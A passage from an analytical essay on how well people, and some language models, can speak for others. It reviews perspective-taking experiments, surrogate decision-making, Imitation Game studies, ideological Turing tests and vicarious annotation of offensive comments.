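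The first 15 of their 25 experiments used standard tests with strangers. Participants judged emotions from faces or postures, told real smiles from fake ones, or tried to detect lies. Some had to imagine being the person in the picture or video, and others received no special instruction. Those who imagined being the other person took longer and said they had tried harder to see things from that person's point of view, but they were slightly less accurate, by about a quarter of a standard deviation overall. The drop was clear in only a few individual experiments, and in one the instruction helped.

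The next nine experiments were closer to assigning a persona. Couples, or strangers who had just met, predicted each other's opinions or their taste in activities, films, jokes and art. In one experiment, business students acted out a performance review as a manager and a partner in the firm, then guessed what the other was thinking. People told to imagine the other's perspective again did slightly worse, as measured by the average distance between their guesses and the true answers. The instruction made no reliable difference on two other measures.

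Telling people to take another person's perspective reduced self-centered errors in one kind of task. Participants read about a girl who puts her violin in a blue container and leaves. Her sister then moves it to a red one. When asked where the girl would look first, participants told to take her perspective were less misled by knowing that the violin had been moved. In other tasks, people don't know in advance whether their own view will mislead them.

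In the last experiment, one member of each of 104 couples predicted how the other would rate 20 statements on a seven-point scale. Some could use any method they liked. Others spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. The rest spent five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements. The partner replied in words, so the predictor still had to convert the answers into ratings.

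| Method | Exactly right, out of 20 | Number they thought they had right | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any method | 4.9 | 12.6 | 1.46 |
| Imagining the partner's day | 4.0 | 13.5 | 1.71 |
| Asking about half the statements | 6.4 to 7.4 | 13.5 to 14.5 | 1.15 to 1.21 |
| Asking about all of them | 8.6 | 14.8 | 0.88 |

Asking others for their views improved accuracy, but imagining those views did not. People who asked about half the statements improved only on that half, partly because the statements had little to do with one another. Answers to related questions might have taught them more. Confidence was almost useless as a guide to accuracy, since everyone thought they had done far better than they had, whichever method they used. *Through a looking glass darkly* also recommends asking as the most widely effective method, and notes that people seem largely unable to tell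 when they are using a good one.

The comparison groups in these experiments were also trying to predict another person, so only the extra instruction to imagine harder failed. The experiments don't show that role-players may as well ignore the persona. The result is still a problem for many persona studies, because Castricato and colleagues gave participants a very similar instruction when they asked them to put themselves into the persona's mindset. Such an instruction gives role-players no new facts about the persona. A description that includes a real person's own answers does, though Eyal and colleagues' evidence suggests it may help only with closely related questions.

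### Speaking for one person you know well

Someone answering for their partner can draw on years of shared experience instead of a group stereotype. In one experiment by Eyal and colleagues, people predicted their partner's opinions using any method they liked, and their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the partner's real answers. The correlation was 0.07 when they made predictions about a stranger they had just met. Familiarity helped, but 0.33 is low for people who had been together for an average of 11 years.

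When a patient can't speak, doctors ask a relative or another representative, known as a surrogate, what the patient would have wanted. To test how well surrogates know this, researchers give hypothetical situations to patients who can still answer and ask their surrogates to predict the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues that combined 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 paired answers. More than 90 percent of the situations involved treatment needed to keep the patient alive.

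*Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* reports that surrogates were right 68 percent of the time. Surrogates chosen by patients did no better than next of kin assigned by law. In dementia research, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* gives a similar median of 71 percent.

If each question has two possible answers, guessing would be right half the time, so 68 percent is a modest achievement. Even a much higher figure can mean very little. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients and their surrogates considered treatments for a stroke. Asked about a clot-dissolving drug, the surrogates matched the patients 96 percent of the time. But 97.5 percent of patients wanted the drug, and surrogates predicted that they would at the same rate. Chance agreement is therefore 0.975² + 0.025², or about 0.951, and Cohen's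 kappa is

(0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18.

A stranger who guessed that every patient would accept the drug would have been right more often than the relatives. Five patients refused it, and their surrogates predicted only one of the refusals. Opinions were more divided on joining one type of clinical trial, and there the surrogates' predictions matched the patients' answers no better than chance (kappa = −0.02). The surrogates knew what patients usually want but showed little sign of knowing when their own relative wanted something different.

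The evidence is mixed on whether surrogates do better when families have already talked about such decisions. The 2006 review found no significant benefit from earlier discussions, and *I Wish I Knew* adds that discussing the patient's wishes seems mainly to make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know. But the dementia review includes a 1994 study by Sulmasy in which earlier discussion was associated with higher accuracy, and a 1997 study in which surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about their values. The half-list result from Eyal and colleagues may explain some of this conflict, because knowing that a patient doesn't want to be a burden may not help a surrogate much to predict whether the patient would accept a ventilator for two weeks.

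Some surrogates may also be choosing what they think is best for the patient instead of predicting the patient's answer. A daughter who does this for her mother may be behaving well. In a study of mostly White, educated American women, 78 percent of surrogates paid more attention to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences. The crowdworker could likewise, without noticing, choose the reply she thinks would do the churchgoer most good.

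Government surveys use household members as stand-ins on a large scale. In the US Current Population Survey, the source of the official unemployment rate, one adult can answer for everyone in the home. Most of its questions are about visible facts, such as whether someone has a job, so a wife can answer for her husband without guessing what he thinks. The results for couples and surrogates suggest she would be much less reliable on his opinions.

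### Projecting oneself and picking out differences

When people know someone well, or think of them as similar, they often project, filling gaps in their knowledge with their own views. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* concludes that surrogates believe in following their partner's wishes but can't entirely set aside their own. Some of their errors may come from the partners feeling differently about risk. People also project onto groups. *Thinking you're different matters more for belonging than being different* cites research in which people based their estimates of their peers' habits and attitudes on their own.

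Projecting your own opinions onto someone else can make your predictions more accurate. In a 1987 study by Hoch that Eyal and colleagues describe, married people would have predicted each other better by giving their own answers, because spouses tend to agree. The experiment with 104 couples also suggests this. People who asked their partners about every statement made predictions closer to their own opinions (a correlation of 0.53) than people who could use any method (0.35).

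Projection makes a persona resemble the player, while a focus on distinctive traits makes it differ from everybody else, so the two usually push a portrayal in opposite directions. When liberals answered the moral questionnaire as conservatives, the focus on distinctive traits had the stronger effect. Liberals care a great deal about harm, so projection would have led them to overstate conservatives' concern with it, but they badly understated it.

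People playing a typical member of their own group can make two errors at once. *A Replication of Stern, West, and Schmitt (2014) Indicates Less False Consensus* reports a survey of 1,005 people in which liberals, moderates and conservatives all overestimated how much their own group agreed. A player who thinks her side is united and judges it by what sets it apart from other groups will portray it as both too uniform and too extreme.

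The crowdworker may make both errors in the same fifty pairs. When only one of the two replies mentions God, she picks it because it seems to fit the persona. When the replies differ in length or friendliness, she can't tell from the persona which to choose, so she picks the one she likes. The company could check for projection by asking her to choose again as herself. If her choices barely changed on the pairs without religious content, she was probably projecting.

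## Tests of whether imitators can pass as members

A crowdworker posing as a churchgoer can show little of what she knows about churchgoers by choosing between pairs of replies. If she had to answer questions in her own words, real churchgoers could read her answers and try to tell whether she was one of them. Researchers have run tests like this with people posing as physicists, blind pedestrians, Christians and supporters of the opposing political party.

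### The Imitation Game

Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, turned a parlor game into a research method they call the Imitation Game. In the parlor game, which also inspired Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence, a man pretends to be a woman and a questioner tries to tell him apart from a real woman.

In the basic research version, three people exchange typed messages without seeing one another. The judge belongs to the target group and writes a question she thinks will expose an outsider. Another member answers as himself, and the pretender, a role-player from outside the group, answers as if he belonged to it. The judge decides which answer is the pretender's and says how sure she is and why. She can then ask another question or give a final verdict.

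The game is meant to measure interactional expertise, which is fluency in a group's talk. People gain it by talking with members over a long time. In *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, Collins (2016) distinguishes it from the ability to do what the group does. For example, the manager of a large physics project may have interactional expertise without ever having built a detector.

Collins, who is not a physicist, tested whether he could pass as one after years among the scientists who search for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space. A physicist sent seven technical questions to Collins and to another physicist, and nine more physicists read both sets of answers. Seven of them couldn't tell which were Collins's, and the other two guessed wrong. The rules helped him, because nobody could ask mathematical or personal questions and the dialogues were edited to remove obvious signs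 of style, as Collins and Evans explain in *Expertise revisited I* (2016). Collins had also spent nearly a decade immersed in the field, while a crowdworker playing a retiree has read only a few lines about one.

### Why minorities may imitate majorities better

If fluency comes from conversation, people who live among a larger group should imitate it better than the larger group imitates them. Color-blind people hear others talk about color all their lives, but most people with normal color vision have seldom discussed color blindness with anyone who has it. The researchers behind the Cardiff experiments report in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) that judges couldn't distinguish color-blind people from the color perceivers they were imitating. People with perfect pitch, who can name a note without hearing another for comparison, showed a similar advantage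 over ordinary listeners. Collins reports that blind people posing as sighted succeeded 86 percent of the time, while sighted people posing as blind succeeded 13 percent of the time.

These experiments had few players. Collins reports that in later games in South Africa, White people understood Black people much better than Black people understood them, although scholars had argued the opposite about the United States. Collins suspects that changing power relations are involved. White South Africans are a small minority who long held power, so the result fits the idea that people learn about those who outnumber them, but not the idea that people without power have to study those who have it.

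Critics think judges cause much of the asymmetry. Color-blind people know that others wrongly think they read traffic lights by the position of the lamps, so a color-blind judge can ask about traffic lights and see whether the pretender makes that mistake. A judge with normal color vision has never had to think about what seeing color involves and may ask something anyone could answer. Ribeiro and Lima argued on these grounds that the game measures what judges do more than what pretenders do. Arminen, Segersven and Simonen (2019), in *Active and latent social groups and their interactional expertise*, call the minority's greater expertise illusory and attribute the results to whether a group actively maintains its identity or is only a passive category.

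Collins and Evans (2016), in *A thousand words is worth a picture*, accept that all three players affect the outcome, but reply that a pretender still has to come up with plausible answers. That is true, but plausible answers are easy to find when the question is easy. Asking both groups the same question would make the comparison fairer.

### Describing how to cross a street

*The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) tested imitation with eight blind and eight sighted people. Each imagined arriving at an intersection with traffic lights and described aloud what they would notice and decide while crossing, once as themselves and once posing as a member of the other group. Seven of the blind participants had been blind from birth and the eighth since the age of three. The sighted participants had little contact with blind people.

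One blind participant described using the curb to line up with the crosswalk, waving a hand forward to warn drivers turning right, and continuing to cross if the light changed halfway. A sighted pretender described listening to the traffic, finding the button, waiting for the beeps, and feeling for lines with a cane. A sighted person could have learned most of the pretender's details by watching blind pedestrians.

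Then 221 judges considered the 32 accounts one at a time and decided whether each was genuine. The judges were 46 blind people, 136 sighted students who rarely met blind people, and 39 sighted orientation-and-mobility specialists, who work in the education and rehabilitation of blind people.

Some judges call nearly everything genuine and others are suspicious by nature. Arsal and colleagues therefore used a measure of sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), that separates the ability to tell real from fake from this general tendency:

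d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate).

A judge's d′ is *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate). The hit rate is the share of genuine accounts she accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of imitations she accepts. The function *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 16 percent about −1. A judge who accepts 84 percent of genuine accounts and 50 percent of imitations has a d′ of about 1, as does a more suspicious judge who accepts 50 percent and 16 percent. A judge who accepts both kinds equally often has a d′ of 0, which is no better than chance.

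The table gives the estimates, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Judges | Telling blind people from sighted pretenders | Telling sighted people from blind pretenders |
|---|---|---|
| Blind people | 0.94 (0.61 to 1.26) | 0.24 (−0.08 to 0.57) |
| Mobility specialists | 0.68 (0.35 to 1.01) | 0.40 (0.07 to 0.73) |
| Other sighted people | 0.44 (0.15 to 0.73) | 0.67 (0.37 to 0.96) |

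Arsal and colleagues correctly predicted that blind judges would be the best at catching sighted pretenders. They also expected blind people to pass as sighted, but both groups of sighted judges caught them more often than chance. When members judged outsiders, d′ was 0.94 in one direction and 0.67 in the other. This asymmetry is much smaller than Collins's 86 and 13 percent suggest, although the measures aren't directly comparable.

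Arsal and colleagues suggest that people who have never seen may be unable to describe seeing, however often they hear others talk about it, whereas sighted people can at least close their eyes. Yet Barratt (2021), in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, describes research by Judy Kim and colleagues in which people born blind had gained a rich understanding of color through language alone. Perhaps a blind person can learn from conversation what sight is for, but not what a sighted pedestrian glances at from second to second.

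The mobility specialists averaged 13 years of experience in their profession. Their estimate was higher than that of other sighted judges (0.68 versus 0.44), but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.076). With only 39 specialists, the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage. They also never had to pose as blind, so they might know more than their judging showed. Still, a company that hired professionals to speak for the people they serve would be relying on an ability this experiment did not find.

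Some judges may have relied on clues that had little to do with blindness. Genuine accounts by blind people averaged 338 words and sighted people's imitations averaged 184, so a judge who trusted longer accounts would have done well. The blind participants were also about 20 years older on average than the sighted ones. Neither clue explains why blind judges did better than sighted judges, because everyone received the same accounts. But the estimates imply that even the blind judges accepted about half of the imitations and only about 80 percent of the genuine accounts.

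### What a blindfold teaches

Blindfolding the sighted participants for an hour might have made their accounts less accurate. In *Stumbling in Their Shoes*, Silverman, Gwinn and Van Boven (2015) had people perform tasks while blindfolded. Afterward, these participants judged blind people less capable of working and living independently than did those who had not simulated blindness. In a second experiment, people who had simulated blindness also expected to adapt more slowly if they went blind themselves.

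In *Crip for a Day*, Nario-Redmond, Gospodinov and Cobb (2017) found similar problems when students simulated other impairments, including ones that require a wheelchair. The students felt more confused, embarrassed and helpless afterward. They felt more warmly toward disabled people, but their attitudes toward interacting with them did not improve.

Neither group of researchers tested whether a simulation helps people pass as members. It could help a pretender describe fear and bruised shins more vividly, but it is unlikely to teach routines like the blind pedestrian's use of the curb and the hand signal.

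### Posing as a Christian in seven countries

In *Evaluating the Imitation Game as a method for comparative research*, Evans, Collins and colleagues (2021) tested whether people imitate a group better where its way of life is more visible. They expected non-Christians to pass as Christians more easily in religious countries than in secular ones.

On each visit to a university, students who were active Christians first played live games against students who were not. The researchers then put the judges' questions into an online survey, and 165 to 241 other non-Christian students answered it as if they were Christians. They paired each set of answers with a real Christian's answers to the same questions and sent every pair to two new Christian judges.

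Judges rated their confidence from 1 to 4, and the researchers counted ratings of 1 or 2 as "don't know". They then calculated

pass rate = 1 − (right − wrong) / (right + wrong + don't know).

If 50 of 100 judgments are right, 20 wrong and 30 unsure, the pass rate is 70 percent. At a pass rate of 100 percent, right and wrong answers are equally common. The judges are then doing no better than guessing, but the pretenders haven't necessarily fooled all of them.

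The table compares the pass rates with the share of each country's people who told Gallup in 2009 that religion was important in their daily lives. All figures are percentages.

| University city | Religion important, national survey | Pass rate, first visit | Pass rate, second visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palermo, Italy | 72 | 99 | none |
| Wroclaw, Poland | 75 | 93 | none |
| Budapest, Hungary | 39 | 84 | 59 |
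| Cardiff, United Kingdom | 27 | 74 | 61 |
| Helsinki, Finland | 28 | 65 | 64 |
| Trondheim, Norway | 21 | 57 | 38 |
| Rotterdam, Netherlands | 33 | 24 | 17 |

Pretenders did best in the two religious countries, as predicted. The Italian figure is less reliable than the sample of 189 pretenders in Palermo suggests, because they answered only six different sets of questions. Many secular Italians have presumably also attended Catholic weddings and religion classes, so some of the pretenders may have been closer to lapsed members than to outsiders.

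Budapest's first pass rate was unexpectedly high. To see whether the local judges explained it, the researchers sent the same answers to Christians in Pécs, a city they expected to be more traditional, and got a similar rate. On the second visit the rate fell to 59 percent in Budapest and 69 percent with judges from Pécs. Evans and colleagues now treat the first result as an outlier, probably due to sampling and the newness of the method. In Trondheim the rate fell from 57 to 38 percent, and the researchers couldn't make a third visit. They give more weight to the 57 percent because it fits their expectations. This is a weak reason, because a prediction is hard to refute if researchers use it to decide which results to trust.

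Rotterdam's low rate appeared on both visits, although the Dutch were about as religious as the British or the Finns in the survey. With help from a Dutch colleague, the researchers concluded that many of their Christian students might come from the nearby "Bible Belt", where orthodox Protestants have their own schools, newspaper and political party. This would fit the theory well, because outsiders would have few chances to talk with people from this community. But the researchers thought of this explanation after seeing the result, and they didn't test it in another Dutch city.

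The company wouldn't have foreseen a community like Rotterdam's from a national survey. Within one country, a crowdworker who grew up around churchgoers might easily pass as one without sharing their beliefs, while another who knows religion mainly from films might fail. Students at one university can also have more contact with some groups than with others. Reisz's *Imitation of life* reports that in early trials at Cardiff, straight students were much better at passing as gay than students who didn't go to church were at passing as Christian.

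### Posing as a political opponent

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a political version in *The ideological turing test* (2011). Another economist, Paul Krugman, had said that liberals can coherently explain what conservatives think because liberals listen to them, but that conservatives could not do the same for liberals. Caplan suggested having each side state the other's views to see whether the other side could tell the imitators from its real members.

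Democrats and Republicans each imitated the other party convincingly in a study of 1,648 people, described in Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*. Participants wrote 100 words beginning "I'm a Democrat because" or "I'm a Republican because", with some telling the truth and others posing as members of the other party.

This result does not necessarily contradict the moral questionnaire of Graham and colleagues, on which role-players exaggerated the gap between liberals and conservatives, because the two tests measure different things. A Democrat who writes that she is a Republican because she loves her country, her guns and low taxes has written something that many real Republicans would write. She may still believe that Republicans care far less about suffering than they actually do, and her 100 words would not show it.

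Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The ideological turing test*, ran a British version with 1,200 people, 200 from each side of disputes about Brexit, veganism and COVID-19 vaccines. Participants wrote arguments for both sides, and people who held each position rated how much they agreed with them. Participants passed if their opponents agreed with their argument for the opposing side at least as much as with arguments by people who held that position. Brand and colleagues found high mutual understanding on all three topics. Those who passed were also less likely to call their opponents ignorant, immoral or irrational.

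Scoring imitators by how much members agree with them rewards a good argument more than a realistic portrayal. A supporter of the European Union who writes two calm sentences about national sovereignty may win more agreement from Brexit voters than a real Brexit voter who writes angrily about immigrants. The calm version is useful for a debate, but a company that wants to know how Brexit voters talk to a chatbot also needs the angry one.

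*The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2025) used the same exercise with 203 participants to make opponents less hostile. The exercise could reduce hostility even if the players' imitations of each other were inaccurate.

### When judges and pretenders share a stereotype

A judge who belongs to a group may not know what its other members are like. *Assessing Gender Authenticity in Computer-Mediated Language Use* (Herring and Martinson, 2004) analyzed conversations from an online game in which some players posed as another gender and others tried to identify them. Pretenders filled their answers with content stereotypical of the gender they were playing, but less conscious features of their style often matched their own gender. The judges paid more attention to the stereotyped content than to the style and were often wrong.

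In an imitation game, a man can pass as a woman by knowing what people expect women to say, while a real woman with unusual tastes may fail. Judges can mistake real members for imitators even when they do better than chance. For example, blind judges thought about a fifth of the genuine accounts by blind pedestrians were fake.

In *Groups and Individuals*, Evans, Collins and colleagues (2019) found a related effect in gender games among British students. Both men and women found it harder to pass when the questions and the real members' answers came from teams rather than individuals. This material came from 84 live games, 48 played by individuals and 36 by teams of two or three. The researchers had expected teams to drop weak questions and filter out eccentric answers.

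The researchers conclude that members share expectations of their group that are narrower than the group itself. A team that must agree on one answer is likely to choose one most women would recognize, and to leave out the view of a member who hates what the others enjoy. Team games may therefore be better at catching pretenders but worse at showing how much women vary.

A group is also easier to imitate when its members differ widely, because almost any sensible answer will sound plausible, even from a pretender who knows little about the group. When members all share one routine or creed, a pretender has to get it exactly right. A high pass rate can therefore mean that outsiders know the group well or that its members vary widely. Rotterdam's low rate could reflect both the isolation of its orthodox Protestants and their agreement with one another.

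### What passing proves

A pretender is unlikely to pass an Imitation Game by luck if the judge asks good questions. She has to answer in her own words, give reasons and avoid mistakes she may not know exist, none of which a rating scale can test. Collins, for example, could hardly have answered seven technical questions on gravitational waves by relying on a stereotype of how physicists talk.

When members reliably spot pretenders, the imitations differ from the real answers in some way, although they may differ only in length. A company could use such a game to reject role-players who clearly don't know the group. It would need to test each role-player several times. *Expertise revisited I* points out that the pass rate for a set of imitators doesn't measure any one imitator's abilities.

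But someone can sound like a person without knowing her opinions. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) had ten groups of three people who knew one another play a version of the test in which one imitated another and the third had to say which was real. They chatted about problems such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and the rules barred unrelated personal questions. Impersonators won $10 if they fooled the questioner. They succeeded in 13 of 30 games, so the questioners did little better than chance. The questioners relied on writing style, signs of personality and biographical facts. Imitating these doesn't require predicting how a friend would answer a survey, which even long-term couples did poorly in experiments by Eyal and colleagues.

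A more basic problem with using role-played answers as data is that these tests don't measure whether imitators give each answer as often as members do. A judge decides only whether an answer could have come from a member. In the earlier invented example, 12 percent of retired churchgoers refuse to visit unmarried couples. If 60 percent of imitators said they refuse, each refusal would be believable, because some real churchgoers do refuse, but the answers together would overstate the refusal rate fivefold.

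The same role-played answers can pass with one judge and fail with another, depending on what each believes about churchgoers. Suppose a judge sees equal numbers of real and role-played answers to this question, one at a time. If she knows how often each group refuses, she should call every refusal a fake and every other answer genuine. She will then be right about 88 percent of the churchgoers and 60 percent of the pretenders, or 74 percent overall. If she shares the pretenders' stereotype and does the opposite, she will be right about only 12 percent of the churchgoers and 40 percent of the pretenders, or 26 percent overall.

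If a judge who knew how often churchgoers and role-players gave each answer could still do no better than chance at telling them apart, the two groups' answers would have the same distribution. Passing would then be strong evidence that the role-played answers represent churchgoers. But this test requires knowing how often churchgoers give each answer, which is what the company hired role-players to find out.

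A company that has already recruited churchgoers as judges can find this out by asking them to answer the questions for themselves.

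## Labels and opinions given in another group's name

Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether language models can replace human participants, but their study also compares how members of 16 groups answered questions for themselves with how outsiders answered the same questions as if they were members. It involved 3,200 people in the United States, with 100 members and 100 imitators for each group. Race, gender, age or disability defined most of the groups, and four, such as Black women, combined race with gender.

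Some imitators were much closer to their target group than others. Of the 100 people who imitated Black men, most were White, but nine were Black, presumably women.

### Members and imitators answer the same questions

One question was about life as a member of the group, for example what it is like to be a woman in American society today. Two more were political. For each identity, Wang and colleagues used a national election survey to pick, from seven topics, the two on which opinion depended most on that identity. For age, these were immigration and criminal justice. Choosing topics this way gave real differences between groups a good chance to appear.

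The remaining questions resembled the work crowdworkers do for AI developers. For the racial groups, participants explained whether they found three online messages toxic. For the gender groups, they rewrote gloomy messages to sound positive, including a complaint that a wardrobe was still too full after its owner had cleared out five bags of clothes.

Participants answered in their own words. For most questions, they then used a five-point scale to rate how hard they had made life sound, how liberal their opinion was or how toxic they thought a message was. For the rewritten messages, software scored how positive the wording was.

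Wang and colleagues compared the texts using a program that turns each answer into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. They first deleted phrases that named the identity. Then they drew 1,000 random pairs of answers from within a group and 1,000 pairs that joined a member's answer with an imitator's, and tested whether the mixed pairs were further apart. They also tested whether members and imitators chose different proportions of each option in the five-point answers.

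In many cases, members and imitators didn't differ significantly. The differences were clearer for some groups, notably Black people and Black women, and smallest when the task was judging toxicity or rewording messages. When asked about daily life, people imitating a racial group or a combination of race and gender tended to make life sound harder than members did. Healthy people made a similar mistake about dialysis. Outsiders may think of hardship first, while members also have jobs and friends to write about.

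### What 100 answers can rule out

A comparison of two sets of 100 answers can miss differences that matter, so the many non-significant results don't show that outsiders can speak for most groups.

Suppose answers on the five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.1. An ordinary test comparing the members' and imitators' averages will then detect a true difference of 0.44 points (0.4 standard deviations) about 80 percent of the time, and a difference half that size about 30 percent of the time. Even if the observed averages are identical, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true difference runs from about −0.3 to 0.3 points.

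The test on the texts has a different weakness. It barely detects a moderate bias, because people within a group already write such different things. Suppose a numerical feature of the answers has standard deviation σ in both groups, and the imitators' average is off by δ. The average squared difference is 2σ² between two members and 2σ² + δ² between a member and an imitator. If δ is 0.4σ, the second average is only 8 percent larger than the first.

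The non-significant results make gross caricature unlikely. With 100 answers per group, an error of 1.5 standard deviations, like the one liberals made about conservatives' concern with harm in Graham and colleagues' study, would have been obvious. But with dozens of comparisons, some of the significant differences could be due to chance, so the study is better evidence about the overall pattern than about any one identity.

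Some participants also seem to have had a chatbot write their answers, which could make members and imitators look more alike. One of the researchers read eight sets of 100 answers about daily life and marked those that looked machine-written. The researcher marked 14 of 400 answers from members and 18 of 400 from imitators, and no more than 8 percent of any set. No automatic check could find these answers reliably, so Wang and colleagues left them in.

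### Language models as imitators

Wang and colleagues also compared the answers of four language models from 2023 with those of members and imitators, using six measures. On the question about daily life, models playing a person with impaired vision were significantly closer to the imitators in 18 of 24 comparisons, and models playing a non-binary person in 16 of 24. When asked about immigration as someone with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned not being able to fully see pictures of crowds at the border. In the toxicity and rewording tasks, the models did not tend to be closer to the imitators. Members and imitators often differed little, so a model closer to the imitators was not always far from the members.

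Newer models show some of the same problems. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, tested five models on 15 combinations of race and gender. The models gave more stereotyped answers when they played non-binary, Hispanic or Middle Eastern people, and less stereotyped answers when the prompt gave only a name, such as "Ms. Garcia", or presented the persona's details as an interview. Researchers could try the same with human role-players, who might think less about the category if the card didn't name it.

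### Predicting what will offend another party

People who label data for another group often just predict which label its members would choose. In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Dutta and colleagues (2023) collected such vicarious labels for comments on the YouTube videos of three American news channels. Democrats, Republicans and Independents said whether they found a comment offensive, and then whether people with other political beliefs would.

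In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Republicans and Independents predicted which comments about abortion would offend Democrats. The two groups largely agreed with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57, but their agreement with the Democrats' own labels was about zero. A researcher who had recruited only Republicans and Independents might reasonably have taken agreement between groups with different politics as confirmation that the predictions were right.

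*Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2024) uses the same 2,338 comments to examine whether one group can stand in for another. If it can, researchers could save money by recruiting fewer people from the group that is harder to find.

The table shows how well each group predicted the others' labels. Every figure corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does. The first three columns compare individual raters, and the last compares the predictors' most common answer for each comment with the target group's.

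| Who predicted for whom | Predictors with one another | Predictors with the target group | Target group's members with one another | Most common answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans for Democrats | 0.164 | 0.140 | 0.176 | 0.330 |
| Independents for Democrats | 0.220 | 0.183 | 0.176 | 0.353 |
| Democrats for Republicans | 0.172 | 0.127 | 0.139 | 0.247 |
| Independents for Republicans | 0.188 | 0.163 | 0.139 | 0.354 |
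| Democrats for Independents | 0.143 | 0.145 | 0.208 | 0.268 |
| Republicans for Independents | 0.141 | 0.171 | 0.208 | 0.323 |

Independents predicted each party better than the opposing party did, and Democrats did worst at predicting Republicans. Democrats also agreed with one another slightly more than Republicans did about what offends Republicans. This is a mild case of role-players agreeing with one another more than members of the group they portray do.

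Which party predicts worse is less clear, because two different analyses of the same collection of comments disagree. Pandita and colleagues describe Democrats as the most isolated in their ability to predict others, whereas an early version of *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* ranks Republicans as the worst predictors. Few of the figures in the table differ significantly from what randomly formed groups of raters would produce, so neither ranking is a sound basis for choosing raters.

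Asking people to predict what another group would find offensive may not have brought their labels any closer to that group's. When raters gave only their own opinions, each group's labels agreed with those of everyone outside it at 0.148 for Democrats, 0.154 for Republicans and 0.178 for Independents, an average of 0.160. The six figures for predictions average 0.155.

A comment under a Fox News video shows how such predictions can go wrong. It joked that officials would soon count abortions as Covid deaths, and ended with an insult to Democrats. All the Independents who rated it found it offensive, as did 78 percent of the Republicans, but only 66 percent of the Democrats. Few people rated each comment, so the percentages are rough. Still, a role-player answering as a Democrat would probably have expected Democrats to be the most offended.

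To remove careless raters, Pandita and colleagues dropped the 25 people who scored lowest on a measure of agreement with other raters. The match between Independents' predictions and Democrats' labels, measured by the most common answers, rose from 0.353 to 0.418, but the match between Republicans' predictions and Democrats' labels hardly changed. The method removes people for disagreeing, as the researchers acknowledge, so it can remove sincere dissenters along with careless raters.

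Pandita and colleagues conclude that Independents can effectively approximate the views of both parties. That conclusion seems too generous for agreement of about 0.35, even if this is better than the alternative. Outsiders can't predict that an insult will offend anyone if they don't notice it, and the paper also warns against relying on Independents where people use coded insults that only the targeted group is likely to notice.

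### How much real raters differ

Stand-ins are most useful when groups differ enough to matter and outsiders know how they differ. In studies that recruited actual members, the average differences between groups are often small.

Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, had three pools of raters label the same 25,500 news comments. One pool identified as African American, another as LGBTQ, and the control pool as neither. Five people from each pool rated every comment. African American and control raters didn't differ significantly in how often they called comments toxic overall. Control raters' odds of calling a comment toxic were 4 percent lower than those of LGBTQ raters. The differences were larger for threats. Control raters' odds of seeing a threat were 18 percent lower than those of LGBTQ raters and 29 percent lower than those of African American raters.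 But control raters were slightly more likely than African American raters to see an insult.

Minority pools rated some comments as more toxic than the control pool did and others as less toxic. A role-player who assumed that minorities take offense more easily would therefore have got some of the labels wrong in direction as well as size. On about 12 percent of comments, a minority pool's average toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. Of these comments, 71 percent mentioned an identity, compared with about half of the comments on which the pools' averages matched exactly.

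Goyal and colleagues take this as support for asking group members about comments that concern them. The evidence is suggestive, but averages of five ratings are noisy. If individual ratings of a comment had a standard deviation of one point, the averages of two pools from the same population would differ by a point or more on about 11 percent of comments. People may also disagree more about comments on identity, regardless of which pool they are in. Comparing two control pools with each other would show how much of the disagreement is related to group membership.

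The recruitment may instead have hidden some real differences. Raters had to match the set answers on at least 75 percent of the screening questions, and the company that hired them preferred the highest scorers. Goyal and colleagues kept ambiguous examples about the two minority groups out of the screening, but people with an unusual idea of toxicity would still have been less likely to get through.

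Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, used a sample that matched the US population by sex, age and race. In one task, 262 people used a five-point scale to rate how offensive they found Reddit comments. Allowing for the other characteristics recorded, Black raters scored comments about 0.29 points higher than White raters did, and people aged 60 to 64 scored them about 0.49 points higher than people aged 25 to 29. Men's and women's scores didn't differ significantly.

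Small gaps like these are easy to exaggerate. Suppose a White role-player knows how White people rate a comment and wants to predict the average Black rater's score. If she ignores race, her prediction will be 0.29 points too low. If she knows that Black raters take more offense but exaggerates the gap by a factor of 2.5, her prediction will be 0.43 points too high. A role-player who exaggerates a gap by more than a factor of 2 would do better to ignore it. On the moral questionnaire, Graham and colleagues' participants exaggerated by an average factor of about 2.

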